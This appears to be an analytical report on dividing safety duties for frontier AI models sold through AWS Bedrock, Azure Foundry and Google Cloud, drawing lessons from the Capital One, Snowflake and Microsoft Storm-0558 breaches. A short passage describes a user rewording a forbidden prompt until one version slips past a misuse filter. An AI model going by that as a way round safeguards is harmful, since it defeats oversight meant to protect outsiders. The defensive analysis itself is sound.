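# Dividing safety responsibility when frontier AI models run on third-party clouds

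## The parties, the model and the safety work to be divided

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The companies that train them, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, sell access directly and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A garden retailer that wants to build an online help assistant on Claude, Anthropic's family of models, can open an account with Anthropic or use Amazon Bedrock, the service on which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from several companies. The choice matters for safety because Bedrock adds a third company. Anthropic trains the model, AWS runs the platform, and the retailer offers the assistant to the public. When somebody misuses the assistant, each of the three can plausibly argue that one of the others is responsible.

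The lab is the company that trained the model and sets its usage policy (the rules on what people may do with it). The cloud host is the company whose platform the model runs on or is sold through. The retailer is the customer, the organisation that buys access to the model and may build a product on it. The end user is the shopper who types into that product.

These companies have other dealings with one another. Amazon sells Claude to business customers through Bedrock, and Fortune (2026) put the paper value of its stake in Anthropic at about $74 billion. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS by April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), and it lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among its competitors. A cloud host can therefore be the lab's shareholder, supplier, sales agent and rival at once, which may affect how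 the two agree to divide the monitoring of their customers.

### How much business passes through the clouds

Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' report on the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing. That is about $7.8 billion of a total $16.286 billion. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), a Chinese-language article that relays Reuters' reading of a confidential draft, puts the share at 11% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) also gives 47% for 2025 and attributes it to sales through Amazon and Google.

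Anthropic counts everything that cloud customers pay as revenue and books the platforms' cut, which Reuters estimates at about 16 cents on the dollar, as a cost. OpenAI has complained that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions. Taking the cut out would lower the 2025 share only slightly, from 47% to roughly 43%. A bigger limitation is that revenue only approximates usage, since a dollar of sales can represent a few long prompts to an expensive model or many short ones to a cheap model.

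At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of it (龙). For many buyers, then, the cloud host sends the bill. Cloud companies also own the data centres and chips that Anthropic's models run on (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A customer who buys directly from Anthropic rather than through Bedrock may therefore still be using a model that runs on Amazon's machines.

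### One prompt, from the application to the reply

Suppose a shopper asks the garden retailer's assistant which two products give off poisonous gas when mixed. The shopper may want to avoid an accident or to poison someone. The retailer's application receives the question first, adds its own instructions and perhaps the shopper's order history, and sends everything on as a prompt. Before sending the prompt, the retailer can read all of it and can drop the request. Neither AWS nor Anthropic has seen the request at that point.

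The shopper signs in to the retailer's application, and the application signs in to the retailer's AWS account. The retailer controls the first login and AWS controls the second, so AWS knows the retailer as its customer but may not know who the shopper is. The developer blog Barking Iguana shows why this matters with an invented example of a free public assistant running on Bedrock. One user triggers the attack filter about forty times an hour. Another consumes roughly ten times the usual amount of text. A third rewords a forbidden question twenty ways until one version gets through, then stops for a day and starts again. The application can tell the three apart by their logins. A company that could see only the application's total traffic would find it much harder to distinguish a persistent attacker from a crowd of curious people.

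Next, a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless, may check the prompt. Some classifiers can block what they catch in real time, while others only flag it for later attention. On Bedrock, the customer can set up Guardrails, which AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications* describes as a configurable set of filters for unwanted topics, harmful content and sensitive information. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS "may" also look automatically for breaches of its own terms or the lab's, but does not promise to check every prompt. A lab can supply classifiers as well.

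If nothing stops the prompt, inference begins, meaning that the trained model runs and turns the prompt into an output. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which were set during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere with no login, classifier or log around it, and can retrain it to refuse less. On Bedrock, AWS keeps a separate deployment account for each lab's models, and the labs cannot enter these accounts, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Anthropic therefore cannot see the shopper's question while Claude processes it. Anthropic still influences this step through its earlier training, which may lead Claude to decline to answer. Claude also reaches customers through other hosting arrangements, some of which give Anthropic a larger role.

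Logging is the hardest step to follow because it can involve up to three separate records. The customer can keep its own log of prompts and outputs, but Bedrock's logging is off until the customer turns it on. AWS may store or review traffic in limited circumstances, and some traffic goes to the lab. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers can set retention for an account or a project, separately in each Region (a geographical group of data centres). Under one setting, zero data retention, AWS writes no prompts or outputs to durable storage and passes none to the lab. Another setting lets Bedrock keep the data and share it with the lab. AWS requires this setting for certain models, but choosing it does not make every model share data.

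This is hard to reconcile with the help page on sharing with model providers, where AWS says without qualification that Bedrock neither stores prompts and outputs nor shares them with labs. That is no longer true for every model, and a critic at Securosis considers the change a broken promise. A customer who wants to know whether anyone at Anthropic could read the shopper's question has to look up the model and the retention setting.

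The reply then passes back through any output filters the customer and AWS have in place, and through the retailer's application, which is the last point where it can be withheld before it reaches the shopper. If no one kept a record of the reply, the shopper may be the only person who ever reads it.

### The duties

Tracing the prompt's path shows most of the safety work that the companies have to divide. In the table, "outsiders" are people who are neither the customer nor its end users, such as a neighbour whom someone plans to poison.

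| Duty | The work | Whom it mainly protects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking misuse | Stopping a harmful prompt or output as it passes | Outsiders, sometimes the end user |
| Checking customers | Finding out who wants access, and for what | Outsiders |
| Monitoring over time | Searching many requests or accounts for misuse that no single prompt reveals | Outsiders |
| Enforcement | Warning, restricting or closing an account | Outsiders |
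| Weight security | Keeping anyone from copying the model | The lab, and outsiders whom an unguarded copy could harm |
| Incident response | Containing a failure, telling those affected, repairing the cause | Anyone affected, including the customer |
| Compensation | Paying for harm that the other work did not prevent | Whoever suffered the loss |

These tasks depend on one another, so it would be a mistake to assign them one at a time. For example, when AWS sends a customer an abuse report, it includes a small sample of prompt identifiers. The customer should acknowledge the report within 24 hours, investigate, deal with the offending users or repair the application, and tell AWS what it found. AWS also sensibly urges the customer to look beyond the sample, since one abusive user may have found a weakness that others can exploit. But the customer is supposed to examine its logs "if enabled",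 and they are off by default. A retailer that never turned them on would have few records in which to look up the identifiers. Enforcement would then fail because of a decision about record-keeping, probably made months earlier for reasons of cost or privacy.

### Security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud

Cloud companies used shared responsibility models as a standard way to divide work with their customers long before they sold language models. A shared responsibility model is a cloud host's statement of which security tasks it performs and which it leaves to the customer. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, hardware, networks and software that run its services. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, meaning what the customer puts there and how the customer configures it.

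The division of work between AWS and its customer depends on the service. A customer who rents a virtual machine on Amazon EC2 must patch the machine's operating system, maintain its own applications and configure the firewall. With Amazon S3, a storage service, AWS runs the operating system and the platform, and the customer manages its data, encryption options and access permissions. Both parties do some tasks, each for its own part. AWS patches its infrastructure, the customer patches its own systems, and each trains its own employees. AWS takes over other tasks entirely, such as guarding the data centers.

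This arrangement works well for the problem it addresses. It makes clear to customers that a locked data centre will not protect them from a badly configured firewall. A fair amount of it also applies to AI. In *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS accepts responsibility for incidents in the Bedrock service itself and leaves customers responsible for the security they choose to put in place. If a thief steals the retailer's AWS password and runs up a bill on Claude, the old division is still a usable starting point for assigning responsibility.

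### Where the two-party model stops fitting

The most obvious problem is that the division leaves out the lab. *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* applies the "of" and "in" distinction to AWS's AI platform and names two parties, AWS and "you". Yet the lab has real powers on the platform. AWS tells public-sector customers to confirm that the lab's policy allows their intended use before they build anything, because labs restrict uses such as surveillance, facial recognition and predictive policing. Some of these restrictions are absolute, and others have exceptions that only the lab can approve. A police department could meet every AWS security requirement and still not have permission to use the model. The department could not learn from the two-party division that the lab exists, let alone which safety tasks it performs.

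AWS also leaves out the end user as a separate party, and instead holds customers responsible for what their end users type into Bedrock as well as for their own inputs. This rule is defensible because the retailer chose to open its assistant to the public and is the only company that can recognise the shopper. But it depends on the retailer having the skill and the records to meet that responsibility.

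Gemini on Google Cloud is a simpler case because Google trains the model, sets the usage policy, owns the platform and runs the model there. Different teams inside Google still have to divide the work, but no contract separates them, and a customer with a complaint has one company to deal with. Amazon's own models are simpler in the same way. For custom versions of its Nova models, AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* commits the company to looking for breaches of AWS's policies only, whereas Bedrock also has to take account of an outside lab's rules when it hosts that lab's model. Google also sells Claude on its cloud, so it is in the simpler position for Gemini but not for Claude.

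Even when one company is both lab and host, there is a deeper problem about whom the work protects. Traditional cloud security protects the customer. The customer's data is at stake, the attacker is somebody else, and a customer who neglects its firewall usually suffers for it. AWS's advice on model inference largely follows this tradition. AWS warns of attackers who waste the customer's resources by forcing a model into endless output, prompts that produce inappropriate replies, and end users who accidentally paste in sensitive information. Its remedies include encryption, access control and monitoring, all of which the customer has good reason to want.

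Misuse monitoring protects outsiders from the customer or the customer's end users. If the customer is an honest retailer and one of its shoppers is planning a poisoning, the retailer will probably cooperate with an abuse report. But if the customer itself is planning the poisoning, it can't be trusted to investigate. Google faces the same problem with Gemini as AWS does with Claude.

The old responsibility model covers only security and compliance. AWS handles misuse separately, through its acceptable use policy and its Trust & Safety team. But both sets of rules apply to the same stored conversations, and they conflict. Zero data retention protects a customer's sensitive prompts by leaving no record of them, but it also removes the evidence needed to spot a poisoner who spreads his questions over several weeks. A division of duties that considers only how to protect the customer will always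 favour deletion, even though the risk falls on the poisoner's potential victim, who has no account with any of these companies.

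## What past cloud breaches show about divided duties

Cloud hosts and their customers have divided security work for long enough that attackers have found many of the weak points. Three breaches are worth examining in detail because responsibility for the failed control differed each time. In the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, the control was mostly the customer's responsibility. In the 2024 breaches of customers of the data company Snowflake, it was arguable who was responsible. In the 2023 breach at Microsoft, the host was responsible, and customers could do nothing about the failure.

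### Capital One: the bank's firewall and Amazon's default

Capital One, a US bank and credit card issuer, kept card applications on servers and storage rented from AWS. A web application firewall was meant to let little besides ordinary web traffic reach one of the servers. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019), sworn by an FBI agent, a mistake in the firewall's configuration let commands from the internet reach the server, which carried them out. The intruder used one command to obtain credentials for an account with "WAF-Role" in its name, apparently the firewall's own. A second command used that account to list more than 700 of the bank's storage folders, and a third copied whatever the account had permission to read.

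Under AWS's shared responsibility model, the bank was responsible for configuring the firewall and deciding which folders the account could open. The permissions mattered as much as the firewall. A firewall does not obviously need access to credit card applications, and the bank told the FBI that this account did not normally list folders at all.

The theft took place on 22 and 23 March 2019. Capital One discovered it seventeen weeks later, on 19 July, and only because a stranger had written to the bank's address for vulnerability reports about a suspicious file on the code-sharing site GitHub. The bank's own logs had recorded the intrusion from the start, including the use of the firewall's account on 22 March to list folders from addresses belonging to Tor, a network people use to hide where they are connecting from. Once the bank knew what to look for, it could match the GitHub file to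 a log entry from 21 April.

Capital One says the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. For most of them, the thief took information from their card applications, such as name, address, date of birth and income. The breach also exposed the Social Security numbers of about 140,000 Americans, plus roughly 4,700 more whom the bank identified only in January 2021, and the Social Insurance Numbers of about a million Canadians.

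The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2020), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million, which went to the US Treasury. The bank also paid $190 million to settle a class action on behalf of the people affected. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) traces the problems to about 2015, when the bank began moving its systems to the cloud without an effective assessment of the risks. The regulator also faulted its network controls and its handling of alerts. Internal auditors missed numerous weaknesses, and when they did raise concerns, the board failed to hold managers to account. Capital One neither admitted nor denied these findings. The order does not criticize AWS, but the OCC brought the case against the bank, so the lack of criticism does not clear AWS.

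Two US senators, Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren, thought Amazon shared the blame and asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden and Warren to FTC*). They identified the technique as server-side request forgery, in which an outsider tricks a server into making a request for them. On each rented machine, AWS's Instance Metadata Service gives software temporary credentials so that programmers don't have to write passwords into their code. An outsider who can make the machine request those credentials may be able to collect them. According to CIO Dive, the senators said that Google and Microsoft had mandatory protections against this technique and AWS did not. According to PubKGroup's *Senators push for FTC probe into Amazon over Capital One*, Amazon replied that the technique was only one of many steps and "could have been substituted for a number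 of other methods".

In November 2019, four months after the bank discovered the theft, AWS released a second version of the service. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that in the new version, software must first send a PUT request to receive a secret token, then present that token with every request for credentials. AWS had studied misconfigured firewalls from other companies and found that the vast majority do not pass on PUT requests, which websites seldom use. The reply that carries the token also expires after one step across a network, so it normally cannot leave the machine. AWS did not mention Capital One in the announcement, but the first weakness it listed was a misconfigured web application firewall.

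AWS left both versions switched on, partly because some customers' existing tools relied on the old one, and told customers to disable the old version themselves. Under the timetable in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023), the quick-start route for launching a machine switched to the new version alone in November 2023, and newly released machine types were to follow in mid-2024. In March 2024, AWS (2024) also gave customers a setting that applies the new version to every machine they launch from then on. The safer default therefore came more than four years after the fix. AWS's *Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) v2* says that machines from before mid-2024 may still have the old version.

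Amazon's reply to the senators is fairly persuasive about Capital One, because with an open firewall and an account that could read so much, a determined intruder might well have found another route. It is less persuasive about AWS's customers as a group. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Superseding Indictment* (2021), the same person scanned the cloud for customers with this firewall mistake and copied data from more than 30 organisations, including a state agency, a public university and a foreign telecommunications company. Going by AWS's own analysis of firewalls, a safer default would probably have protected many of them, even if they had made other mistakes.

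### Snowflake: passwords without a second check

Snowflake runs a platform on which companies store and analyse their data. In the spring of 2024, thieves used stolen passwords to log in to many of its customers' accounts. Most of what is known comes from Mandiant, an incident response firm owned by Google Cloud. SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* reports Mandiant's finding that infostealers, malicious programs that collect saved logins, took the passwords from computers that Snowflake did not own. Some of the passwords were several years old and still worked, according to CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake related attacks*. The accounts also lacked multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone, so a username and password were enough to log in.

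Investigators notified about 165 organisations of potential exposure, so 165 is better read as a rough upper limit than as a count of proven thefts. *Cyberattacks on Snowflake customers more widespread than initially believed*, from teiss, names Ticketmaster, Santander and Advance Auto Parts among those hit. The people whose records the notified organisations held must far outnumber the organisations themselves.

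The earliest known intrusion dates from 14 April. Five days later, Mandiant began examining stolen records from a database it could not yet identify. Candid.Technology's *UNC5537 targets Snowflake customer databases in extensive data theft* describes how the records led to one Snowflake customer, which learned of the breach when someone alerted it. Mandiant had found several more victims by 14 May, and it and Snowflake informed law enforcement on 22 May. Five days was quick for such a case, but the data had already been stolen, and investigators took another month to see that one group was attacking many customers.

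The traceable costs fell on customers. ETDA, a Thai government agency that catalogues hacking groups, lists a November 2024 US indictment over the extortion of $2.5 million from three victims.

CyberInsider's *Hackers target Snowflake customer instances for data theft and extortion* reports that Snowflake denied early reports that it had itself been breached. Mandiant's findings support the denial, since it traced every incident it handled to a customer's credentials. Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* describes the victims as organisations that had neglected their credentials. There is a good case for that view, because a customer knows who works for it and who has left, can change old passwords, and could have turned on two-factor authentication.

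But knowing how the thieves got in does not settle who should have stopped them. Snowflake checked every login, so it could have refused those that offered only a password. After the thefts it said it was "developing a plan to require" multi-factor authentication, which suggests that a requirement had been feasible in some form. Automated programs also log in to databases and can't type in a code from a phone, so Snowflake would have needed another method for them, and customers would have needed time to adapt. That is a reason to phase the rule in, but a weak reason to leave the choice to each customer indefinitely, since one rule at Snowflake could have replaced 165 separate decisions.

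### Microsoft: a stolen key that opened every mailbox

Microsoft hosts email for companies and governments on a service called Exchange Online. Users who sign in receive a token, a digitally signed pass that the mail servers accept in place of a password. Microsoft signs these tokens with a key that only it should hold. Anyone else who has the key can forge tokens for other people's mailboxes without logging in, so strong passwords and two-factor authentication don't protect those mailboxes.

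In May 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, began reading email using login tokens forged with a stolen Microsoft signing key. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes Microsoft's mistakes. The Board was a US government panel of officials and private-sector experts that investigated major incidents. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Its staff replaced keys of this type by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process led to a large outage. Microsoft had no automatic alert for old keys that were still valid.

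The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. At customers' request, Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business keys in one list, but it had not properly updated the software that distinguished them. The business mail system therefore accepted passes signed with a consumer key. The key and this flaw gave Storm-0558 access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

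The group used that access on 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. It read the mail of the US Commerce Secretary and the ambassador to China, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft believes the group chose to limit the number of victims to lower its risk of being caught.

Microsoft learned of the intrusion from the State Department, whose security team noticed odd activity in its mail systems on 15 June and contacted the company the next day. The department paid for a premium licence that included a log of mailbox access, and it had written its own rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag access by programs that did not normally open mailboxes. The rule had produced false alarms before, but the team investigated anyway. Microsoft at first assumed an ordinary theft of passwords or devices, and took ten days to establish that somebody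 was forging authentication tokens with Microsoft's own key. The first intrusion it could find dated from 15 May, but it normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, so the true start may have been earlier.

Few if any other victims had bought the premium log, and Microsoft could not supply it afterwards because it had never collected the data for them. On 23 June, for example, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the group had taken data two days earlier. Other records later showed that the group had been in since 6 June. Microsoft switched on premium logging at that point, but it captured only what happened from then on. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, imitated the group's method and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the premium log, so any victim that had the log and the skill to read it could have caught them.

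Notifying the victims also went badly. Don Bacon, a member of Congress, received an email asking him to change his password and thought it looked fraudulent. He changed the password another way and learned a month later from the FBI that somebody had read his mail. In September 2023, Microsoft published an explanation of how the group had probably obtained the key, from a file saved when a system crashed. It soon realised that it had no evidence of the key in any such file and admitted this to the Board in November, but it did not correct the public explanation until March 2024. In the meantime, customers were deciding how far to trust Microsoft's cloud in the belief that it had found and fixed the problem. When the Board issued its report, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

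The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The most damaging part is its comparison of Microsoft with other hosts. Google, for instance, records many of the passes it issues and can check incoming ones against that record, which would expose a forgery. The Board imposed no fine but made 25 recommendations. One was that hosts should give customers logs of all access to their business data, including the host's own access, at no extra charge, and keep them for at least six months. Microsoft had by then stopped charging for some of this logging. It also cooperated fully with the review, and Joyce (2024), who sat on the Board, credits the company in *Cyber Safety Review Board* with significant work on its security.

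Capital One paid an $80 million penalty for its failure as a cloud customer, while the Board's review of the host's failure led only to recommendations. The difference probably has less to do with fault than with who had jurisdiction, since a banking regulator can fine a bank and the Board could not impose fines.

### Unsafe defaults, unread logs and failures beyond the customer's reach

In all three cases, the default was the less safe option. AWS machines supplied credentials by the older method, Snowflake accepted a password alone, and Microsoft reserved its most useful mail log for customers who paid more. Hosts are understandably reluctant to tighten defaults, because doing so breaks some customers' software or adds to storage costs, and draws immediate complaints. The losses from a lax default come later and fall mostly on customers and the people whose data they hold.

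The same incentive exists on AI platforms, and Bedrock likewise leaves customers to set up prompt logging and Guardrails. When a division of duties assigns a setting to the customer, it should therefore also record what happens if the customer never changes it, and who has the authority to change the default for everyone. Better defaults have limits, though, since no Amazon default would have made Capital One, a large bank with an audit department, read its own alerts.

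In all three breaches, someone other than the company whose control had failed raised the alarm. A stranger alerted Capital One, outside investigators found the Snowflake thefts, and a customer told Microsoft that its key had been compromised. "Logging" in a responsibility table can cover several distinct jobs: recording activity, keeping the record, giving access to those who need it, and reviewing it. Capital One recorded the activity but failed to review it. The Commerce Department might have reviewed the activity, but it lacked the logs to do so.

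Giving every customer free logs would help, but less than it seems. The State Department drew on three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access when it wrote its detection rules. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed the mailbox access log in detail, and small customers would struggle to do so. No single customer can see all the evidence, either. Each of the 30-odd organisations in the AWS case could observe at most one intrusion, as could each Snowflake customer. The hosts served all of them and were best placed to notice the same method appearing in one account after another. That is a strong argument for giving hosts some duty to look across accounts, even where each customer is responsible for its own.

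Storm-0558 presents a different problem, because the division of duties was clear. Signing keys and login systems are part of what AWS calls security "of" the cloud, so replacing the key was Microsoft's job and not the State Department's. Microsoft did not do it, and its customers had no way to check. A retailer that uses Claude through Bedrock depends on AWS's login system in the same way. Duties of this kind have to be open to outside inspection as well as clearly assigned. The Board proposed that CISA check each year which safeguards the major hosts use and publish the results.

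### How far the comparison carries over to AI models

These breaches were thefts of customers' data, so customers had a reason to help detect them. In 2023, the State Department detected the breach by investigating an ambiguous alert on the eve of a holiday weekend, because its own mail was involved. Detection by customers cannot be relied on when the customer is the one misusing a model. Past breaches are more comparable to cases where thieves use stolen credentials to run AI models at the account holder's expense, because the customer is again a victim.

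The log that exposed Storm-0558 recorded access to mailboxes, whereas spotting misuse of a model often requires the prompts and outputs themselves. Storing those gives an intruder more to steal. The Board's six-month minimum for access logs should not be read as support for keeping everyone's conversations that long.

Revoking a key stopped Storm-0558, but it would not disable a stolen copy of a model's weights. None of these cases involved an AI lab, so they offer little guidance on dividing work between a lab and a host.

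Three large breaches also reveal little about how often each kind of failure occurs. Investigators examined them because they were serious, whereas nobody writes a report when a default setting prevents an attack unnoticed. The breaches are good evidence that a division of duties can fail in these ways, but weak evidence about which party fails most often.

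## Finding out who runs the model

Buyers of AI models can be less sure who runs them than Capital One, which knew it was renting machines from Amazon, or the State Department, which knew Microsoft ran its email. If a manager at the garden retailer tells the security team that the company will use "Claude on AWS", the team can't tell whether Amazon or Anthropic will run the model, because each runs such a service. Both services accept an AWS login, and the charges for both appear on an AWS bill.

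Much of the safety work falls most naturally to the inference operator, the company that runs the software serving the model, because it can screen prompts with a classifier, record replies and block abusive accounts. The operator need not own the hardware. Anthropic, for example, often runs its models on a cloud company's machines.

Three other roles are easy to confuse with this one. In data protection law, a data processor is a company that handles personal data on another's instructions. If shoppers type their names and addresses into the assistant, the company that handles those prompts for the retailer is its data processor. A service-level agreement (SLA) guarantees things such as how often the service will be available, and the buyer needs to know which company gives it. An independent auditor's report is often the closest a retailer can get to inspecting the operator's systems, but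 it covers only the services within its scope, which may not include everything the cloud host sells.

The table sets out the main arrangements. "Confirm" marks a point the buyer should get in writing from the seller. The dates are those of the companies' statements or of reports about them.

| Arrangement and date | Operates inference | Where it runs | Processes prompts and outputs | Terms and service guarantee | Audits |
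| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock (May–Nov 2026) | AWS | AWS | AWS | AWS's terms and Anthropic's usage rules; confirm guarantee | AWS's |
| Claude Platform on AWS (May–Nov 2026) | Anthropic | AWS for newer workspaces; possibly elsewhere for older ones | Anthropic | AWS's and Anthropic's terms; confirm guarantee | Outside AWS's standard reports |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Azure (June–Nov 2026) | Anthropic | Azure | Anthropic | Anthropic sells and guarantees the service | Confirm |
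| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Anthropic (June–Nov 2026) | Anthropic | Anthropic's infrastructure | Anthropic | Anthropic sells it; confirm guarantee | Confirm |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed (July–Nov 2026) | Google | Google Cloud | Google | Google sets data rules and quotas; confirm guarantee | Google Cloud's |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed (Oct 2026) | Anthropic | Google Cloud | Anthropic | Google sends the bill; confirm the rest | Confirm |
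| OpenAI models on Azure (July 2026) | Microsoft | Azure | Microsoft; confirm | Confirm | Azure's; confirm scope |
| OpenAI models on Bedrock (April–Sept 2026) | AWS | AWS | AWS; confirm | Confirm | AWS's; confirm scope |
| OpenAI models on Google Cloud, preview (Oct 2026) | Confirm | Google Cloud | Confirm | Google sends the bill; confirm the rest | Confirm |
| Claude in AWS GovCloud (Nov 2026) | Probably AWS | GovCloud | Probably AWS | Confirm | Confirm |

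### Two Claude services on AWS

On Bedrock, AWS runs the inference software on infrastructure it controls and is the only data processor. The alternative, Claude Platform on AWS, became generally available on 11 May 2026. AWS (2026) announced it as a service that Anthropic operates, with data processing "outside the AWS security boundary". AWS checks the customer's credentials and collects payment. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic does the rest, including setting each customer's usage limits.

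There are good reasons to sell both services. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* promises that the platform will get new features the same day as Anthropic's own service, and recommends Bedrock to companies that need AWS alone to process their data. Problems arise when a buyer assumes that what is true of one service is true of the other.

A hospital whose lawyers have approved AWS for patient records could choose a model it can use there and still end up with a service that isn't covered by either AWS's or Anthropic's arrangements for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. In a May 2026 comparison with Bedrock, AWS describes Claude Platform on AWS as a third-party offering outside its standard compliance programmes and audit reports. Bedrock comes with AWS's HIPAA eligibility, but Claude Platform on AWS does not, and AWS makes customers "solely responsible" for checking that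 the service meets their legal requirements. Anthropic has its own HIPAA programme, but in November 2026 it did not offer that programme on Claude Platform on AWS.

The location of the service has also changed. In June 2026, AWS warned that data might be stored outside AWS and that prompts might go to Anthropic's primary cloud. Anthropic now promises to process prompts and store content on AWS infrastructure, but only for workspaces (divisions of a customer's account) created since 18 September 2026. It may still use other infrastructure for older workspaces. A customer with one older and one newer workspace could therefore have prompts processed on different companies' machines under the same product name. Customers can restrict processing to the United States, but that setting doesn't determine whose data centre Anthropic uses.

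The service's move onto Amazon's machines did not make Amazon the operator. AWS had excluded the service from its audits because it was a third party's product, not because of where the servers were, so the move is no reason to think the audits now cover it.

AWS and Anthropic have given different accounts of who processes the data. In May and June, AWS listed both companies as data processors. In November, Anthropic named itself as the processor of prompts and outputs, and said that AWS processes billing and identity data. These accounts may well be compatible, since AWS has to know who its customers are to bill them. But if the retailer records only that "AWS and Anthropic" are processors, its staff won't know which company to ask when a shopper wants a conversation deleted.

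A company that switches from Bedrock to Claude Platform on AWS also enters a new contract. AWS's service terms govern the service, but Anthropic's commercial terms, data processing addendum and usage policy apply as well. A company that has used Claude only through Bedrock may never have accepted Anthropic's commercial terms, so its lawyers should read them before its engineers sign up.

### "Hosted on Azure", but operated by Anthropic

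Microsoft offers Claude in two forms on Foundry, its platform for AI models. The labels "Hosted on Azure" and "Hosted on Anthropic" show where the model runs. Anthropic operates both forms, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*.

Both companies say publicly that Anthropic runs the Azure-hosted version of Claude. When that version became generally available, Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* stated that Anthropic "operates the inference and is the data processor". Microsoft agreed in its own announcement and also named Anthropic as the SLA provider, so a customer would rely on Anthropic's guarantee if Claude stopped responding on Microsoft's servers. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported in June that Microsoft's documentation also describes Anthropic as the seller.

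Even so, the marketing is easy to misread. Anthropic's announcement calls the service "Azure-native", meaning that Claude works with a customer's existing Azure logins, networks and billing. One engineer quoted in InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* instead used "Azure native" to distinguish OpenAI's models from Claude, which Anthropic operates. He said OpenAI's models were much easier to get approved in German companies. A buyer who hears the phrase from a salesperson should ask which meaning is intended.

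The choice of host is also easy to miss in the software. Each Claude model appears once in Foundry's catalogue, and the customer chooses the host from a menu labelled "Model version". For models that can run on either Azure or Anthropic's infrastructure, the default is Azure. But in November 2026, Fable 5.2, which Google describes as Anthropic's most capable generally available model for technical work, was available only on Anthropic's infrastructure. If the retailer started with Claude Opus 5.5 on Azure and later upgraded to Fable 5.2 in the same portal, its prompts could leave Azure while its login and bill stayed much the same.

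Anthropic's safety systems can flag content for Anthropic to review, even when the model runs on Azure. InfoQ reported in the summer that flagged content could leave Azure as an exception. In November, Anthropic said that for Azure-hosted deployments it stores flagged content on Azure, and that only records without prompts or outputs, such as safety scores and usage data, go to its own systems. This should reassure customers who worry about where their data is stored, but not those who object to Anthropic's staff reading it, since staff can review flagged content wherever it is stored.

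For European buyers, the main obstacle was where prompts were processed. InfoQ found no European data zone for Claude on Foundry, and a deployment in Sweden could still send prompts anywhere for processing. An anonymous Reddit user who worked with a large Dutch bank said the bank did not allow Anthropic models through Foundry for this reason. That is weak evidence about banks in general, but the limitation was real, and in November Foundry customers could still choose only global or US processing. InfoQ also mentions that the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data held abroad, applies to Anthropic as an American company. This is a poor reason to prefer OpenAI's models on Azure, because Microsoft is also American.

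### Google Cloud's two arrangements

Google sells Claude on Agent Platform, formerly called Vertex AI. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* describes Google as the operator. Google governs how the service handles data, sets customers' quotas and decides when to retire each model, sometimes on a different date from Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* describes Google as the data processor for this version. In July 2026, Google Cloud said that Claude on Agent Platform inherits Google Cloud's security controls, including compliance with HIPAA and with FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services.

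That description was incomplete by the end of October. *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) announced that an "Anthropic-managed" option was generally available alongside the existing one. Both run on Google's cloud and Google bills for both, but Anthropic operates the new service and processes its data (Digital Matters, *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA*, 2026). Google Cloud now tells buyers there are "two distinct ways" to use Claude on its platform.

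Programmers need to be especially careful with the names, because Anthropic supplies separate connecting software for each version. The software for the Google-managed service is still called `AnthropicVertex`, after the platform's old name, while `AnthropicGoogleCloud` connects to the service that Google does not manage.

The available models may also differ. Google Cloud advertises Fable 5.2, but the newest Fable model on Anthropic's November list for the Google-managed service was 5.1. The list may have been out of date. If it was accurate, a buyer who wanted the newest model could get it only by accepting Anthropic as the operator.

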